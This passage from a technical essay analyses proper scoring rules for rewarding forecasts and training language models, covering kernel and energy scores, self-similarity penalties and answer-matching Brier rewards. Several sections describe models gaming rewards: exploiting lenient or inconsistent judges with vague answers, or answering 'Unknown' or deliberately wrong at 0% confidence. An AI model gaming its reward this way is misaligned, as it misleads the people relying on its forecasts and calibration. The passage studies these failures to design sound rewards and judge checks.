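for any finite set of texts and any weights $a$, positive or negative. Properness requires this only for weights that sum to zero, because $p$ and $q$ both sum to one. The score is strictly proper if the sum is above zero for all such weights except when every weight is zero. The ceasefire scores pass this stricter test.

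Cosine similarity always satisfies the basic condition, because the double sum is then the squared length of the vector $\sum_t a(t)\,e_t$. With a cosine judge, a dishonest report lowers the expected score by half the squared distance between the average embedding under the report and the average embedding under the belief. Statisticians call that distance the *maximum mean discrepancy* and use it to test whether two samples come from the same source. Estimating it takes many draws from both distributions, but each ceasefire has only one outcome. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2025) explains that the kernel score can work with a single outcome and matches the squared discrepancy up to a constant that depends only on the true distribution.

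In the simplest case, exact match, the payment becomes $p(o)-\tfrac12\sum_t p(t)^2$. *Generalized Engression Models* (Shen, Guo and Bach, 2026) identifies this as half the Brier score for a question with several options. On a yes-or-no question it equals $\tfrac12-(p-y)^2$, the usual Brier payment less a constant.

The *energy score* uses distance in place of similarity. As a payment, it is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x-x'\rVert^{\beta}-\mathbb{E}\lVert x-o\rVert^{\beta},$$

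where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the report and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over such draws. It is strictly proper for any exponent $\beta$ between 0 and 2, excluding both ends. Waghmare and Ziegel note that its one-dimensional version, with an exponent of 1, is the score meteorologists use most for numerical quantities. Partial credit for near misses is therefore compatible with honest forecasting, provided that the payer also makes the matching charge.

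### Charging a policy for repeating itself

A policy is already a distribution over texts, so a developer can apply the kernel score without asking it to state any probabilities. Let $u(t)$ be the expected similarity of text $t$ to the outcome, as before. Raising the probability of $t$ slightly changes the policy's expected kernel score in proportion to

$$u(t)-\sum_{t'}\pi(t')\,s(t,t').$$

The factor of one half has gone because $t$ can be either of the two draws in the charge. In practice, the developer samples $n$ answers to a question and gives the $i$-th answer the reward

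$$r_i=s(t_i,o)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(t_i,t_j),$$

its similarity to the outcome minus its average similarity to the policy's other answers.

If the policy writes each text as often as it believes that text will be the outcome, its other answers have the same distribution as the outcome. The two averages are then equal for every text, so no answer has an advantage. The table gives the average reward for each answer at four stages a policy might pass through.

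| What the policy currently writes | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | −0.40 | +0.40 | +0.04 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | −0.36 |
| A and B equally often | 0 | 0 | +0.04 |
| A 45%, B 45%, C 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a policy always predicts peace, training pushes it mainly towards predicting war. Once it predicts peace and war equally often, predicting sporadic fighting more often increases its reward, until it does so 10% of the time.

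The penalty for similarity to other answers also removes the advantage from some of the judge's quirks. Suppose the judge adds 0.05 to a polished answer in every comparison. The answer gains 0.05 for its similarity to the outcome and loses 0.05 for its similarity to the other answers. The effect also cancels for a hub text that scores 0.7 against everything. The reporter's habits still matter, because an honest answer is now a plausible draw from the news summaries that might appear, including their style. To estimate the chance of peace, someone has to sort many sampled answers by the outcome they give for the truce.

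A bonus for variety works this way only if it has the right weight. In the ceasefire example, the best policy would write C 20% of the time with half the proper weight and 5% of the time with double. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) train language models with a reward of this form in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*. They offer a lower weight as an option for developers who want closer matches and less variety, but the reward is then no longer proper.

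GRPO can unintentionally weaken the penalty for answers that resemble each other. Subtracting the group's average reward is harmless when each answer's reward is independent of the other answers, but this penalty makes the rewards dependent. In a group of two, both answers receive the same penalty, so subtracting the average cancels it and leaves the plain similarity reward. With $n$ answers, a fraction $(n-2)/(n-1)$ of the penalty remains. For a group of four, that is two thirds, and the ceasefire policy would settle at 15% for C. Jelassi and colleagues use a corrected baseline that accounts for this dependence.

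*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trains a model to state probabilities. It drops the KL penalty because the penalty would also move the optimum. It still subtracts the group average, since each stated probability is scored independently of the others.

### SanSi and exact matching

Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, tested the exact-match version. Their model reads a passage, a question and a list of options, and gives a probability for each option without writing any text. In one experiment, they trained it normally for 200 steps and then switched to reinforcement learning for the rest of the 1,000 steps. The model drew 32 answers from its own probabilities, and each answer $a$ earned

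$$r(a)=\mathbf{1}[a\text{ is correct}]-p(a).$$

This is the self-similarity penalty in another form. When similarity means exact match, an answer's average similarity to the model's other answers is $p(a)$, the probability that the model gives that answer again. This probability comes from how the model samples its answers, not from any confidence it states.

Averaged over the model's draws, the direction of the update is

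$$\sum_a \nabla p(a)\,\bigl(d(a)-p(a)\bigr)=-\nabla\,\tfrac12\sum_a\bigl(p(a)-d(a)\bigr)^2,$$

where $d(a)$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and $\nabla$ means the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Training therefore lowers half the Brier penalty, although no step computes that penalty.

Gan and colleagues also subtract the group's average reward. Because their penalty uses the exact probability, this only multiplies the update by 31/32. Like Chandak and colleagues, they don't divide by the standard deviation. With two options, dividing by it would discard the distance between the stated probability and the result.

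They compared this method with ordinary supervised training on 10,027 test questions.

| Measure | Supervised training | Reward minus stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| Calibration error | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| Overconfident answers when the evidence was missing | 17.5% | 21.6% |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was lower with the reward in all three training runs. But the model trained with the reward more often committed to an answer when it should have given every option the same probability because the passage lacked the information needed. The supervised loss was itself a sum of two proper scores, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of subtracting the probability. It does show that a model can learn usable probabilities from the success or failure of its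 own sampled answers, at least after a short supervised start.

Exact matching gives no partial credit, so it discards information when the options have a natural order. For graded answers, *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) adds a *ranked probability score* to the training reward. This score penalises probability on grades far from the correct one more than probability on grades near it. It is a kernel score in which the distance between two answers is how many grades apart they are.

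### Scoring text from samples

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that needs a score of this kind because it cannot compute the probability of a text. Most language models choose the next *token*, a word or word fragment, from a fixed vocabulary. This one predicts a list of numbers that encodes several tokens at once, and a second network turns the numbers back into text. There are infinitely many possible lists, so the model can draw samples but cannot assign each one a probability.

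The model was trained with the energy score. At each step, it draws eight candidate lists. The loss rises with their distance from encodings of the real text and falls with their distance from one another. With four tokens per list, the model performed about as well as strong conventional models while using much less computation, so a score of this form can train a general language model.

To compare it with conventional models, the researchers estimated the Brier score from pairs of samples. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two independent samples and $y$ is the real text, the estimate is

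$$\mathbf{1}[x_1=y]+\mathbf{1}[x_2=y]-\mathbf{1}[x_1=x_2].$$

Each match with the real text adds a point, and a match between the two samples subtracts one. In the ceasefire example, honest sampling would average 0.415 and a policy that always predicted peace would average −0.10. A single pair gives a noisy estimate, but it is correct on average.

The full measure, BrierLM, applies this estimate to sequences of one, two, three and four tokens and takes the geometric mean. Across conventional models at various stages of training, its correlation with *cross-entropy*, the average log penalty on the next token, was −0.966. The correlation is negative because better models have a higher BrierLM and a lower cross-entropy. The rank correlation was −0.991, so counting matches between samples ranked the models almost exactly as scoring their stated probabilities did.

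Four-token samples can match exactly by chance, but two news summaries of a ceasefire almost never would, so scoring forecasts of that length requires a graded similarity measure that gives partial credit for near matches.

### Results with graded similarity

Jelassi and colleagues trained models with graded similarity on programming and translation. They computed similarity from embeddings made of a frozen copy of the model's activations at three depths. The policy wrote several eight-token continuations of a real text, and each was rewarded for its similarity to the real continuation, minus a penalty for its similarity to the other samples.

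Their translation experiment includes a plain similarity reward for comparison. In that version, the reward was the model's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a human translation, with no penalty for repeating itself. The table also gives scores on COMET, the trained measure that Deguchi and colleagues attacked, for the model's single preferred translation and for the best of 16 samples.

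| Training | Cross-entropy on real translations (lower is better) | COMET, one translation | COMET, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | 0.644 | 0.745 |
| Fine-tuning on human translations | 1.78 | 0.717 | 0.795 |
| BLEU reward | 2.45 | 0.697 | 0.761 |
| Embedding similarity with the charge | 1.67 | 0.725 | 0.795 |

The BLEU reward improved the translations but made the model's probabilities for real translations worse than before training. Gandhi and colleagues found a more severe effect in the same direction for conversation. The reward with the penalty improved both the translations and the probabilities. The two rewards also use different measures of similarity, so the penalty may account for only part of the difference in results.

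The programming results follow the same pattern. Rewarding the model for code that passed its tests raised cross-entropy from 0.34 to 0.77, while the embedding reward lowered it to 0.21, and the model solved slightly more problems. In some runs, the researchers added ordinary training on the real text, but even without that training, the embedding reward gave lower cross-entropy than fine-tuning.

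Replacing the trained embedding network with a randomly weighted one made results only modestly worse. This fits the theory, because properness depends on whether the embedding distinguishes different distributions, not on whether its scores match human judgments of similarity.

The proof above does not cover the reward used in these experiments, which differs from the exact kernel score. The researchers rescale the embeddings using the policy's current samples, and they normalise the similarity to the real text but not the penalty term. The tasks also involve far less uncertainty about events than a forecast does, and a continuation of eight tokens could name a winner but is too short to describe a month of a ceasefire.

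### When the forecaster chooses the answers together

A person can't easily report a probability for every possible text, so a payer might ask for a short list of answers and give each equal weight. The payer must then decide whether the charge includes *self-pairs*, which compare an answer with itself. The estimate in Waghmare and Ziegel leaves them out, which makes it correct on average for independent draws, but a forecaster who chooses the answers deliberately can exploit the omission.

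| Two answers submitted | Expected payment without self-pairs | Expected payment with self-pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A and C | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| C twice | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Two independent draws from the belief | 0.302 | 0.203 |

Without self-pairs, submitting peace and war scores 0.60 for similarity to the outcome and loses only half of 0.2, for a total of 0.50, compared with 0.302 from honest sampling. With self-pairs, the list gets the same kernel score as a report that gives 50% to each answer, and no list can beat the honest 0.302. A list of 20 answers could reach 0.302 by naming peace nine times, war nine times and sporadic fighting twice.

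Weather forecasters face the same choice. They often issue an *ensemble*, a set of simulations started from slightly different conditions. They call a score "fair" if it favours ensembles whose members behave like draws from the same distribution as the weather. Fair versions of kernel scores leave out self-pairs, which is reasonable when a computer generates the members independently.

Self-pairs should be left out when a policy samples its predictions independently, because including them weakens the part of the penalty that the policy can change. With self-pairs included and two samples per question, the ceasefire policy would write C 20% of the time. But a policy that writes several predictions in one response, as in the experiment by Chang and colleagues, can coordinate them as a person can, so its score needs to include self-pairs.

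Short lists also limit what a forecaster can express. With a list of one, the charge is always 0.5, so the forecaster again faces the plain similarity reward, and "sporadic fighting" is the best answer. A payer can avoid this by letting the forecaster assign a probability to each text on the list.

### Beliefs that an embedding cannot separate

With cosine similarity, the kernel score elicits only the average embedding, which different beliefs can share. Suppose the agency asks about both the truce and a border crossing. One forecaster thinks it equally likely that the truce holds and the crossing opens, or that the truce fails and the crossing closes. Another thinks it equally likely that the truce holds and the crossing closes, or that the truce fails and the crossing opens. If the embedding adds a separate vector for each fact, both beliefs have the same average embedding, so either forecaster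 could submit the other's report and expect the same payment.

The energy score with an exponent of 1 can distinguish the two reports. Suppose the vectors for the four facts are at right angles and of equal length, and each full embedding has length 1. Either forecaster's average penalty is then 0.35 for the honest report and 0.65 for the other's. With an exponent of 2, which is equivalent to using cosine here, the average penalty is 0.50 for both reports.

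Texts with identical embeddings get the same score, whatever the exponent. If "the truce will hold" and "the truce will not hold" had the same embedding, a forecaster could move probability between them without changing the score.

When two outcome texts have nearly identical embeddings, a forecaster still has an incentive to report honestly, but it is weak. Suppose two opposite texts have a cosine similarity of 0.96, like the reversed drug instructions in Frias's audit, and a forecaster gives the first a 60% chance. Reporting 100% instead lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.16 under exact match, but by only 0.0064 under the cosine kernel score. The energy score preserves more of the incentive, since its penalty for misreporting is 5 times smaller than it would be for texts with embeddings at right angles, while the cosine penalty is 25 times smaller. A payer who cares about negation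 still needs an embedding that represents it clearly.

Jelassi and colleagues state that, for their reward to be strictly proper in general, the embedding must be rich enough that any two distributions with the same average embedding are identical. They conjecture that their large embeddings come close to meeting this condition.

### Checking a prompted judge

Similarity scores from a prompted language model are not guaranteed to be positive definite. Suppose the model scores "sporadic fighting" at 0.9 against both peace and war, but peace against war at only 0.2. No embedding could produce these scores as cosines, because a cosine of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees, which puts peace and war at most 52 degrees apart, while a cosine of 0.2 requires 78 degrees. With these scores, the kernel score would again reward forecasting something the forecaster thinks impossible. A forecaster who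 gives peace and war a 50% chance each would expect a score of 0.30 for reporting that belief and 0.40 for putting all the probability on sporadic fighting.

The judge may also give different scores when the two texts are swapped. Suppose it scores sporadic fighting at 0.7 as a forecast of peace or war, but scores peace or war at only 0.5 as a forecast of sporadic fighting, so the average is still 0.6. Someone with the original belief would now do best by reporting 32.5% for peace, 32.5% for war and 35% for sporadic fighting, which earns 0.3145 instead of the 0.302 for reporting honestly. Scoring every pair in both orders and using the average makes honesty the best strategy again.

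Asymmetry in the similarity measure does less harm in training. The two averages in a sampled answer's reward still cancel when the policy is honest, if that answer is put in the forecast's position in every comparison, including comparisons with the policy's other answers.

A developer can test a judge before using it. They collect perhaps 100 texts, including likely outcomes, vague forecasts and samples from the policy, and score every ordered pair, which takes 10,000 comparisons. Averaging the two orders gives a symmetric table $K$. Only weights that sum to zero matter, so the developer then subtracts each row's mean and each column's mean, adds back the overall mean, and computes the *eigenvalues* of the result. If none is negative, the kernel score is proper for those texts. One eigenvalue is always zero because of the subtraction, and a second zero means that some different beliefs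 earn the same reward.

For the original ceasefire scores, the eigenvalues are 0.80, 0.27 and 0. For the judge that gives sporadic fighting 0.9, they are 0.80, 0 and −0.13. The eigenvector for the negative value has weights in the proportion 1, 1 and −2 for peace, war and sporadic fighting, so the profitable lie is to move probability from the first two to the third. Small negative eigenvalues may come from random variation in the judge's scores, so the developer should repeat the comparisons to see whether they persist.

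Setting the negative eigenvalues to zero and rebuilding the table fixes the problem, but only for texts already in the table. A more general method is to have the judge score every text against the same 50 reference summaries and treat the 50 scores as an embedding. The dot product of two embeddings is always positive definite, even if the judge's own scores are asymmetric. This method also needs only 50 judgments per text, however many texts the payer compares. It can't distinguish texts with the same 50 scores, so the reference summaries have to cover the differences that matter to the agency.

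A judge that passes the eigenvalue test on one set of texts may fail it on another. A policy's writing changes during training, so a developer who uses the judge's scores directly has to repeat the test on the policy's new answers.

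## Is it enough for the judge to check whether an answer matches?

A judge that only decides whether a short answer is right doesn't need consistent similarity scores for every pair of texts. Most trained open-ended forecasters therefore use answer matching. The model gives its best answer in a few words and states a probability $q$ that the answer is right. Once the event is over, the judge compares the answer with the recorded one, and the model receives

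$$R=\begin{cases}2q-q^2 & \text{if the answers match,}\\ -q^2 & \text{if they do not.}\end{cases}$$

Someone who gives an answer with 70% confidence earns 0.91 if it is right and loses 0.49 if it is wrong. An answer given with 0% confidence earns 0 either way.

Let $\pi$ be the true chance, given what the forecaster knows, that the judge will find a match. The expected reward is

$$\pi(2q-q^2)-(1-\pi)q^2=2\pi q-q^2=\pi^2-(q-\pi)^2.$$

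This is highest at $q=\pi$, so the forecaster does best by stating the true chance, which gives an expected reward of $\pi^2$. Since $\pi^2$ rises with $\pi$, the best answer is the most likely one. A forecaster who gives peace and war a 45% chance each and sporadic fighting 10% expects 0.2025 from answering "peace" or "war" and 0.01 from "sporadic fighting", the middle answer that scored highest under a similarity reward.

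The forecaster also has to say that "peace" is more likely to be wrong than right. No score can elicit a degree of certainty without the answer it belongs to, but this one elicits both. It doesn't elicit how the other 55% is divided.

### The theorem behind the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed this reward for training models to answer questions. They write it equivalently as 1 point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty on the stated probability. They prove that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated probability equals the chance that the answer is correct. They also prove that, among answers with correctly stated probabilities, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be correct.

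They also work out which other penalties could replace the Brier score. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the reward be $\lambda c-S(q,c)$, where $S$ is a penalty and $\lambda$ is the bonus for being correct. The first part of the theorem holds exactly when $S$ is proper. The second also requires

$$S(p,1)-S(p,0)\le\lambda\qquad\text{for every }p\text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

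Suppose a forecaster honestly states $p$ and then finds an answer slightly more likely to be right. Switching to it moves some probability from being wrong to being right. On that probability, the forecaster gains the bonus $\lambda$, but the penalty changes from $S(p,0)$ to $S(p,1)$. If the penalty rises by more than $\lambda$, the forecaster is better off giving the less likely answer.

For an answer given with confidence $p$, the Brier penalty if the answer is right minus the penalty if it is wrong is $(1-p)^2-p^2=1-2p$. This never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 for a right answer is enough to offset it. For the log penalty the difference is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no fixed bonus is large enough. With a bonus of 1 and the log penalty, an honest guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.23. A deliberately wrong answer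 given with 0% confidence gets a reward of 0, so an honest guess does better only if its chance of being right is above about 65%.

Leaving out the bonus creates the same problem even with the Brier penalty, because a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, may lead models, particularly larger ones, to do this.

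They tested their reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often had to answer without enough information. The resulting model answered 62.1% of test questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for a model rewarded for correctness alone, and its calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On six other datasets, the error was lower (0.21 instead of 0.46) but still large. During training, an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the recorded string, so these results don't show what happens when a language model decides what counts as a match.

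### Forecasting questions made from the news

Chandak and colleagues applied the reward to forecasting, using a language model as the judge. They had one language model write up to three questions about each of 248,321 news articles. A second model threw out unsuitable questions and rewrote those that gave away the answer. This left 52,183 questions, each from a different article. One question made the same way asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the recorded answer is "Yulia Svyrydenko".

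The rewriting was necessary because more than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer. A model trained on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting. The open-ended format also helped. On new open-ended questions, a model's average score under the reward above rose from −0.009 to 0.086 after training on 20,000 open-ended questions, but only to 0.004 after training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions.

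The final 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, came out in December 2025. On 302 test questions from news outlets not used in training, it scored better than GPT OSS 120B, a model 15 times its size.

Chandak and colleagues tried three rewards before choosing one. They use "Brier score" to mean the whole reward defined at the start of this section, including the bonus for a correct answer.

| Reward | Expected value of an honest report | What the trained model did |
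|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone (1 for a match) | $\pi$ | Its probabilities scored worse than a constant 0 |
| Brier score alone | $\pi^2$ | Answered "Unknown" in about 40% of samples |
| Accuracy plus Brier score | $\pi+\pi^2$ | Answered "Unknown" in about 4% of samples |

The first result is unsurprising because a reward for accuracy alone ignores the stated probability. The third reward did best overall, with higher accuracy than the second and the same Brier score on the validation questions.

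The second and third rewards both favor reporting the most likely answer with its true probability, but they differ in how much they reward a weak guess. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.01 under the Brier score alone and 0.11 when accuracy is added. Answering "Unknown" at 0% earns nothing under either, and noise in training can easily hide a difference of 0.01. Adding accuracy raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 in Damani and colleagues' formula. With $\lambda=1$, their condition only just holds at $p=0$, so the incentive to find a better answer almost disappears for answers that are unlikely to be right.

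Overconfidence can also lead the model to write "Unknown". A guess with true chance $\pi$ and stated probability $q$ earns $2\pi q-q^2$ on average, which is above 0 only if the stated probability is less than twice the true chance. A model that states 30% for a guess with a 10% chance loses 0.03 on average under the Brier score alone, so training can teach it to stop guessing before it learns to lower its probabilities. If the reward also includes accuracy, the same guess earns 0.07 on average.

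"Unknown" at 0% is a perfectly calibrated answer, because it never turns out to be right. It just withholds whatever the model does know.

People paid this way would face similar incentives. Suppose a day of research would raise a forecaster's chance of being right from 10% to 20%. Their expected payment would rise from 0.01 to 0.04 under the Brier score alone, and from 0.11 to 0.24 with accuracy added, so adding accuracy gives them more reason to do the research. Cautious people may also state probabilities below their beliefs under the Brier score alone. Being right then pays $2q$ more than being wrong, so stating a lower $q$ makes the payment more predictable.

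### What a lenient judge rewards

This reward elicits the probability that the judge accepts the answer. That differs from the probability that the answer is true if the judge makes mistakes or accepts answers that are too vague.

Suppose the aid agency asks what will happen at a closed border crossing in March. A forecaster could answer "the army will reopen it to aid trucks", which the judge has a 40% chance of accepting. They could also answer "there will be changes at the crossing", which has a 70% chance because it fits a partial reopening, a new inspection regime or an attack on the gate. If the forecaster reports these probabilities honestly, the expected reward is $0.4^2=0.16$ for the precise answer and $0.7^2=0.49$ for the vague one. Adding accuracy to the reward raises these to 0.56 and 1.19, so the vague answer still scores higher.

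Calibration statistics would not reveal the problem. The forecaster says 70% and the judge accepts 70% of such answers, so calibration is perfect, and measured accuracy is higher than it would be with precise answers. The vague answer may be entirely true, unlike a forecast of sporadic fighting from someone torn between peace and war, but it does not help the agency decide whether to send trucks. In the extreme case, some judges have accepted answers with no content.

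Occasional mistakes by the judge matter most when an answer is unlikely to be right. Suppose the judge accepts every right answer and also 5% of wrong ones. An answer with a 40% chance of being right then has a 43% chance of being accepted, which is a small distortion. An answer with a 2% chance of being right has a 6.9% chance of being accepted, so stating 6.9% earns the highest expected reward. Anyone who reads 6.9% as the chance that the answer is right will overestimate that chance more than threefold.

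One remedy is to specify in the question how detailed the answer must be. Each question in Chandak and colleagues' dataset specifies the source that will settle it, the date and the required form of the answer, such as a person's full name as given in the official announcement. About 65% of the answers in their training data are names of people or places. Requiring a full name leaves little room for vagueness about people, but a question about a place should specify whether the answer must be a city or a country. Otherwise, the judge might accept "Europe" for "Geneva". Many things worth forecasting don't have an answer of this kind. A filter on the type of answer, which also removed numerical answers, cut their question set from 150,500 to 62,279.

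The judge can also be stricter. Chandak and colleagues told theirs to require a close match with the recorded answer, while allowing for differences in capitalization and common aliases. They used a different judge for evaluation so that a model that had learned to exploit the first would not automatically get a good final score. Using a second judge helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

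Developers can check whether the judge is too lenient by reading a sample of the answers it accepted. If about 5% of them are wrong or too vague, estimating that rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes around 475 answers. Developers can also have the judge compare each accepted answer with outcomes that did not happen. If the judge accepts "there will be changes at the crossing" for both a reopening and an attack, the answer is too vague to be useful. Developers should repeat these checks as the model's answers change during training.

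The payer could also multiply the reward by a weight that is higher for more detailed answers. If the weight depends only on the answer, and not on the stated probability or the outcome, the forecaster still does best by stating the true chance of acceptance. In the border example, the precise answer would need slightly more than three times the weight of the vague one to become the better choice. But if a language model assigns the weights, forecasters could exploit its judgments too.

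### Several answers with their probabilities

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a single answer leaves out the rest of the forecaster's belief. They derive their reward from the Brier score for questions with several options by assuming that the forecaster gives every other answer a probability of 0. In a footnote, they call this assumption technically incorrect and say that forecasters should ideally report every answer they consider possible.

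*Beyond Sharpening* (2026) gives an example of what models lose by committing to one answer. In a group of problems that a model cannot tell apart, 70% have the answer A and 30% contain a subtle condition that makes the answer B. A model that always answers A gets no more credit from a majority vote than one that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. The second model still produces B, so further training can teach it when B is right.

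Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained models to list several answers in one response, each with a probability. For $K$ answers with stated probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_K$, the reward is

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{K}c_i-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-c_i)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The model earns a point for each correct answer and pays the average Brier penalty. A further reward for correct formatting discourages repeated answers and, when only one answer can be right, probabilities that add up to more than 1.

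If answer $i$ has a chance $\pi_i$ of being correct and the model states the true probabilities, its expected reward is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\Bigl(1-\frac1K\Bigr)\pi_i+\frac{\pi_i^2}{K}\right].$$

Each term rises with $\pi_i$, so the model does best by listing the $K$ most likely answers. With $K=3$, the ceasefire forecaster would report its whole belief of 45%, 45% and 10%. But if ten cities were equally likely to host a summit, the best report would list only three of them, at 10% each. A reader could tell that the remaining 70% was on other cities, but couldn't tell which ones.

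Puri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give three answers. They tested it on medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, on questions with missing information and one right answer, and on programming tasks. The table compares it with a model trained to give one answer and a probability, which they sampled three times per question.

| Task | Correct answers per set, one-answer model | Correct answers per set, three-answer model | Top answer correct, one-answer model | Top answer correct, three-answer model |
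|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.65 | 0.77 | 55% | 43% |
| Missing information | 0.22 | 0.27 | 17% | 19% |
| Programming | 0.89 | 1.38 | 27% | 48% |

The three-answer model found more correct answers on every task, and on the medical cases it used 510 tokens per set instead of 1,378. But its top diagnosis was right less often. An agency that needs a single best guess might prefer the one-answer model, while one that has to prepare for several possibilities would probably prefer the three-answer model.

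The stated probabilities were much less reliable on the questions with missing information. The right answer was among the model's three only 27% of the time, so an honest model would usually have left most of the probability unassigned. Instead, the model's three probabilities tended to add up to 1, even though honest probabilities would have earned a higher reward. The calibration error for its top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the one-answer model. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a strong habit from earlier training that reinforcement learning did not break. On the medical cases, the calibration error for the top answer was only 0.01.

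These tests did not involve a judge that accepts overlapping answers. A ceasefire forecaster could list "the truce holds", "the truce holds with violations" and "there is no full war", and a lenient judge might accept all three after a single outcome. The reward would then count what is really one prediction three times. The limit on the sum of the probabilities makes this worse, because the true probabilities of overlapping answers can add up to more than 1. Forecasters would need to list answers that cannot be true together.

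*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) also extends Damani and colleagues' reward to a distribution over answers, and its tests include medical questions. Puri and colleagues describe it as mainly about calibration, while in their own work they also aim to find more correct answers with less computation.

### How well models forecast open-ended questions

Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, let agents give up to five answers per question. If $p_o$ is the probability stated for answer $o$ and $y$ is the right answer, the score is

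$$1-\sum_{o}\bigl(p_o-\mathbf{1}[o=y]\bigr)^2=2p_y-\sum_o p_o^2,$$

where the first sum covers the listed answers and the right one, and $p_y$ is 0 if the agent did not list it. With a single answer, this is the reward defined at the start of this section. The researchers prove that it is proper. An honest forecaster expects the sum of the squared chances of the listed answers, so the ceasefire forecaster would earn 0.415 by listing all three outcomes and 0.2025 by listing only peace. The limit of five means that the score elicits the five likeliest answers.

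Goel and colleagues tested agents on 330 questions about events between January and March 2026, releasing news to them day by day. The best agent, GPT 5.5, ended with the right top answer on 25% of questions. It reached 31% when it answered each question separately, one day before the question resolved. Many agents scored below 0, so they would have done better by giving no forecasts. Apart from bad luck, this can happen only if an agent gave some answers a probability more than twice their true chance. GPT 5.5 was also overconfident, giving a probability of at least 50% to 27% of its wrong top answers.

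Stronger models have come out since those tests, so current results are probably better, but yes-or-no questions still appear to be much easier. FutureSearch, which builds forecasting agents, tested several on 2,015 such questions between June and August 2026. The best agent's Brier penalty averaged 0.112, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The two sets of questions differ in subject as well as form, so the scores can't be compared directly.

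*AlphaBet* applied OpenForecaster's training method to a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, and got mixed results on questions with fixed lists of options. The Brier penalty, which runs from 0 to 2 on these questions, rose from 0.731 to 0.765 on one benchmark and fell from 0.612 to 0.583 on the other. Both changes are small compared with the margins of error. On the first benchmark, giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771, almost the same as the trained model's score.

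The paper's explanation is that the model had learned to forecast from articles supplied to it, and searched for less evidence when it had to find its own. The test also required a probability for every option, but the model had been trained to give only one. The researchers kept that probability and divided the rest evenly among the other options, which may have made the model look less informed than it was. Their own method, which trains the model to search and to give a probability for every option, achieved 0.626 and 0.528. The two methods differ in too many ways to say how much of the gain comes from eliciting the full distribution.

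### Forecasts longer than a few words

A yes-or-no verdict does not make it easier to grade the long forecasts that Chandak and colleagues leave aside. Suppose a paragraph about the ceasefire makes ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right. If the judge requires all ten to be right, the paragraph has a 35% chance of acceptance and an expected score of 0.12. A single claim has an expected score of 0.81, so the forecaster would score higher by deleting the other nine.

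If the judge instead accepts paragraphs that are mostly right, the forecaster can include more detail, but "70%" then means the chance that the judge will consider the paragraph close enough. A reader can't tell from it how likely the truce is to hold, or which of the ten claims the forecaster doubts.

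## Can a written forecast be scored properly as text?

A payer could work out what the ten-claim paragraph implies about each point and score the points separately. Wu and Hartline built such a system, Elicitation GPT, to grade students' reviews of each other's homework. A language model reads the texts, and a fixed formula calculates the score.

### Turning text into numbers

The system starts with a batch of comparable true texts, such as an instructor's reviews of several answers to one homework problem. For the ceasefire, the batch could be the March news summary and summaries of 20 earlier months in similar truces.

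A language model first condenses the batch into a list of points, such as "the truce held", "the border crossing closed" and "the parties met for talks". It then records which summaries agree with each point. The share that agree becomes the point's *prior*, the probability that someone with no special knowledge would give it. The model then reads the forecast and records "yes", "no" or "not mentioned" for each point. If the forecast doesn't mention a point, the system treats the forecast as reporting the prior for that point.

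The score for each point comes from a *V-shaped* rule. Let $p$ be the prior, at most one half, and let $y$ be 1 if the point turned out true and 0 if not. In the form that *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* gives, a "yes" earns

$$\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac{y-p}{1-p},$$

a "no" earns the same with a minus sign before the second term, and silence earns one half. If the crossing closed in 20% of the months in the batch, the scores are as follows.

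| What the forecast says | Score if the crossing closes | Score if it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| It will close | 1 | 0.375 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It will stay open | 0 | 0.625 |

A forecaster who knows only the prior expects 0.5 from all three, so guessing doesn't raise the expected score. Correctly predicting the unusual event scores highest. Suppose the truce point has a prior of 50%, and the forecast reads, "The truce will hold, but the crossing will close." If both things happen, the forecast scores 1 on each of those points and 0.5 on the talks, which it doesn't mention, for an average of 0.83. If the truce holds but the crossing stays open, the average falls to 0.63.

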